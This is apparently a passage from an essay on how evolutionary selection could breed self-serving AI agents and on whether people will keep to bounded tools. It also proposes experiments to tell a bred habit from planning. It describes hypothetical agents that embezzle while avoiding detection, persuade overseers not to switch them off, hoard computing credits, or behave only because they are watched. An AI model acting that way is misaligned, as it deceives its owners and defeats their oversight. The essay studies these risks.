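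The best reply is that customers select agents as breeders select animals. A business that buys an accounting agent wants correct accounts, and will drop an agent that moves money into a fund of its own. The Human Progress article makes this comparison with dogs and cattle, which treats the market as a form of selection by task score. The weakness of this reply, as Hendrycks's example shows, is that customers can reject only what they notice. The agent that avoids getting caught exploits the market as a program might exploit a flawed evaluator, and fines, audits and liability correspond to better evaluators.

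Hendrycks's scenario also describes how selection for task scores could turn into selection for survival. In the scenario, which he calls speculative, agents make themselves essential to power grids or financial systems and persuade their overseers not to switch them off. An agent then stays in use and leaves copies partly because it protects itself, as a Core War program does. The accounting agent reaches this point when its owner can no longer replace it.

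Very little of this applies to the function that assigns jobs to Google's machines. Competitors might copy it, but copying would not give it a way to influence whether it stayed in use. Hendrycks is writing about agents with open-ended goals, access to bank accounts and power over other systems. His proposed remedies also suit such agents: careful design of their motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that reward cooperation.

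### Will people keep to tools?

If bounded programs are safe mainly because of their bounds, it matters whether people will be content with them. More than a decade ago, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could be. A tool in his sense calculates which action would do best and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does when it scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent calculates the action and carries it out. Since both start with the same calculation, he thought that programmers could nearly always choose the tool.

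In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler developed a related idea, that many specialised services, each with a bounded task, could together provide everything people want from a general AI system, without a single agent that pursues its own goals. Hubinger and colleagues give a technical reason to favour this approach. In their model, a service with a narrow task has less need to become a planner because it faces few kinds of situation. AlphaEvolve fits Drexler's picture well, since it returns code to customers, who decide whether to use it.

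In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives two reasons to think that tools will lose to agents. The first is economic. If a person who approves each decision takes up half of the time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, and a competitor who removes the person can go much faster. People also want results more than advice, and would rather be at their destination than have directions to it. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, according to Gwern, the human partner had become a source of mistakes by about 2007.

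Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that takes what it is given. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act and only give advice, so it can match any tool and will sometimes beat it. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

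*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool's own advice could lead to the same change. If someone asks a very capable tool for the most efficient plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of every available resource, including the AI system itself, so the best plan may be to let the system act.

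Evolutionary search has moved partway toward what Gwern expected, since agents now write the edits in systems such as Vesper. But those agents work during development, and they can still produce a function that packs circles. A company can use an agent to build a tool and get much of the speed Gwern describes without putting an agent in charge of its data centres. Google made a similar choice when it picked an evolved function over a neural network to schedule its jobs.

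People can also want an agent without wanting it to have persistent goals. For example, a passenger who wants a car to drive itself home also wants it to stop there. Gwern's argument shows that people will often pay for autonomy within a task. It gives less reason to think they will pay for aims that outlast the task, although a firm that tells an agent to increase profits indefinitely comes close to asking for this. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The fourth premise is therefore true of much evolved software today, but ordinary purchasing decisions could make it less true.

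### Telling a bred habit from a plan

Suppose that an evolved agent did start to collect computing credits. Selection might have bred the habit, the agent might have worked out that credits would be useful, or the underlying model might have picked up the behaviour in its training. The three explanations predict different responses to changes in the experiment:

| Change | If selection bred the habit | If the agent planned it | If it came from the model's training |
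|---|---|---|---|
| Choose parents at random instead of by score | The habit stops spreading | Little change | Little change |
| Offer credits that can't serve the agent's goal | The agent still takes them | The agent leaves them | The agent may take them |
| Tell the agent that holding credits now costs points | The habit fades over generations | The agent stops at once | The response varies with the model |
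| Move the evolved scaffold to another model | The habit stays with the scaffold | It depends on how well the new model plans | The habit changes or disappears |

The second row is the most useful for separating a drive from a plan. People like sugar even when they have eaten enough, because natural selection gave them a taste for it that doesn't depend on calculating their needs. A planner has no reason to take what it knows is useless. The experimenter would have to make clear that extra credits are useless, because an agent that expects another task tomorrow could sensibly save credits for it.

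The pattern in the first row has more than one possible explanation. Selection by score may favour hoarding directly, but it may also favour agents that plan better, and better planners may collect more credits when credits help. Random selection of parents would slow the spread of hoarding in either case. Hitchhiking would also produce this pattern. To check for it, researchers could delete the hoarding instruction from an agent's scaffold and rerun the tests. If the score stayed the same, the instruction had spread alongside something else, not because it raised the score.

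Reading the agent's reasoning can also help. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). His example of reward hacking is a simulated boat that learned to spin in circles because that earned points, though it had no concept of a reward. A language model might instead seek reward without hacking it. It could see a way to cheat on a programming test, reason that a grader would probably notice, and write honest code. Its behaviour would look perfect although it was acting only for the reward. Similarly, an agent that leaves a pile of credits alone might have no interest in them, or it might expect someone to be watching.

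A handful of trials would not be enough to tell these cases apart. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared the goals agents pursued across more than 100 training histories and more than 250 new environments. A similar study of evolved agents would vary the evaluator, the starting model and the environment. It would also include some searches that rewarded holding credits, which should produce agents that hoard them. If the tests failed to detect hoarding in those agents, finding none in agents evolved to fix software would be very weak evidence that they don't hoard.
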